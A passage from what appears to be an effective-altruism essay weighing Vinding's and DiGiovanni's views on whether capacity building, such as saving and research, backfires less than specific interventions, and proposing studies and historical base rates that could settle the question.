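The first three rows are specific interventions, and the other four are ways of building knowledge, money or numbers. The table can't show how often each kind backfires, because critics and defenders picked the cases to make a point. In several cases the reversal is only suspected, since nobody has shown that the strategy did more harm than good. Still, the table makes it hard to maintain that capacity building as a whole avoids reversals. Vinding's claim looks more plausible if he limits it to private study and ordinary savings, as he largely does, because no row covers either.

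Even then, fewer known reversals needn't mean a lower risk. Suppose altruists have examined 50 specific interventions and five forms of quiet capacity building, and a fifth of each group backfired. They would know of ten reversals in the first group and one in the second, though the risk was the same in both. Altruists have written far more about bednets and meat than about the off-target effects of a savings account.

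Vinding adds that research uncovered the reversals, often without much effort, which suggests that more research would find more of them. This is a fair point about how easy discoveries are, but it supports research only if the new verdicts are better than the old ones. A donor who gave up campaigning against beef after reading Tomasik has improved her choice if the argument about chickens is the last important one, but may have made it worse if another remains to be found.

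Vinding's point that unspent money can pay for a response to new discoveries doesn't depend on counting. It means that most discoveries about particular projects wouldn't undermine the case for saving, though a discovery about saving itself could.

### What would narrow the dispute

DiGiovanni can accept nearly all of this evidence because he is concerned about effects on lock-in events whose consequences may last for millions of years. The longest study of values covers 26 years, and the Burt estate case covers about a century.

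Better records could at least answer the questions about near-term effects. Giving What We Can could ask to see donation receipts from a random sample of pledgers who have stopped reporting. A training programme such as MATS could follow both the applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. After ten years, the difference between the groups would show how many people the programme had moved into safety work and how many into capabilities, which a survey of successful people can't show. To measure imitation, researchers could ask a random sample of savers to tell their friends what they are doing, and a year later compare those friends' donations with those of other savers' friends.

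To avoid cherry-picking examples of reversals, researchers with no stake in the dispute could list every strategy that altruistic organisations recommended in, say, 2010, including saving and research, and count how many the same organisations now consider harmful. If quiet capacity-building strategies had been reversed at least as often, proportionally, as the others, Vinding would lose one of his arguments.

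The chance that successors push in the right direction matters most, since the saver's case in the earlier calculation failed when that chance was about 51 per cent. Historians could estimate a similar chance from decisions that settled a matter for generations, such as constitutions, borders and technical standards. For each decision, they would record what the people who tried to shape it hoped to achieve, then judge whether their efforts served those hopes 50 years later. A success rate near one half would count heavily against saving for a future chance at influence. A rate of 70 per cent would be harder for DiGiovanni to answer, though he could reply that none of those decisions involved superintelligent machines.
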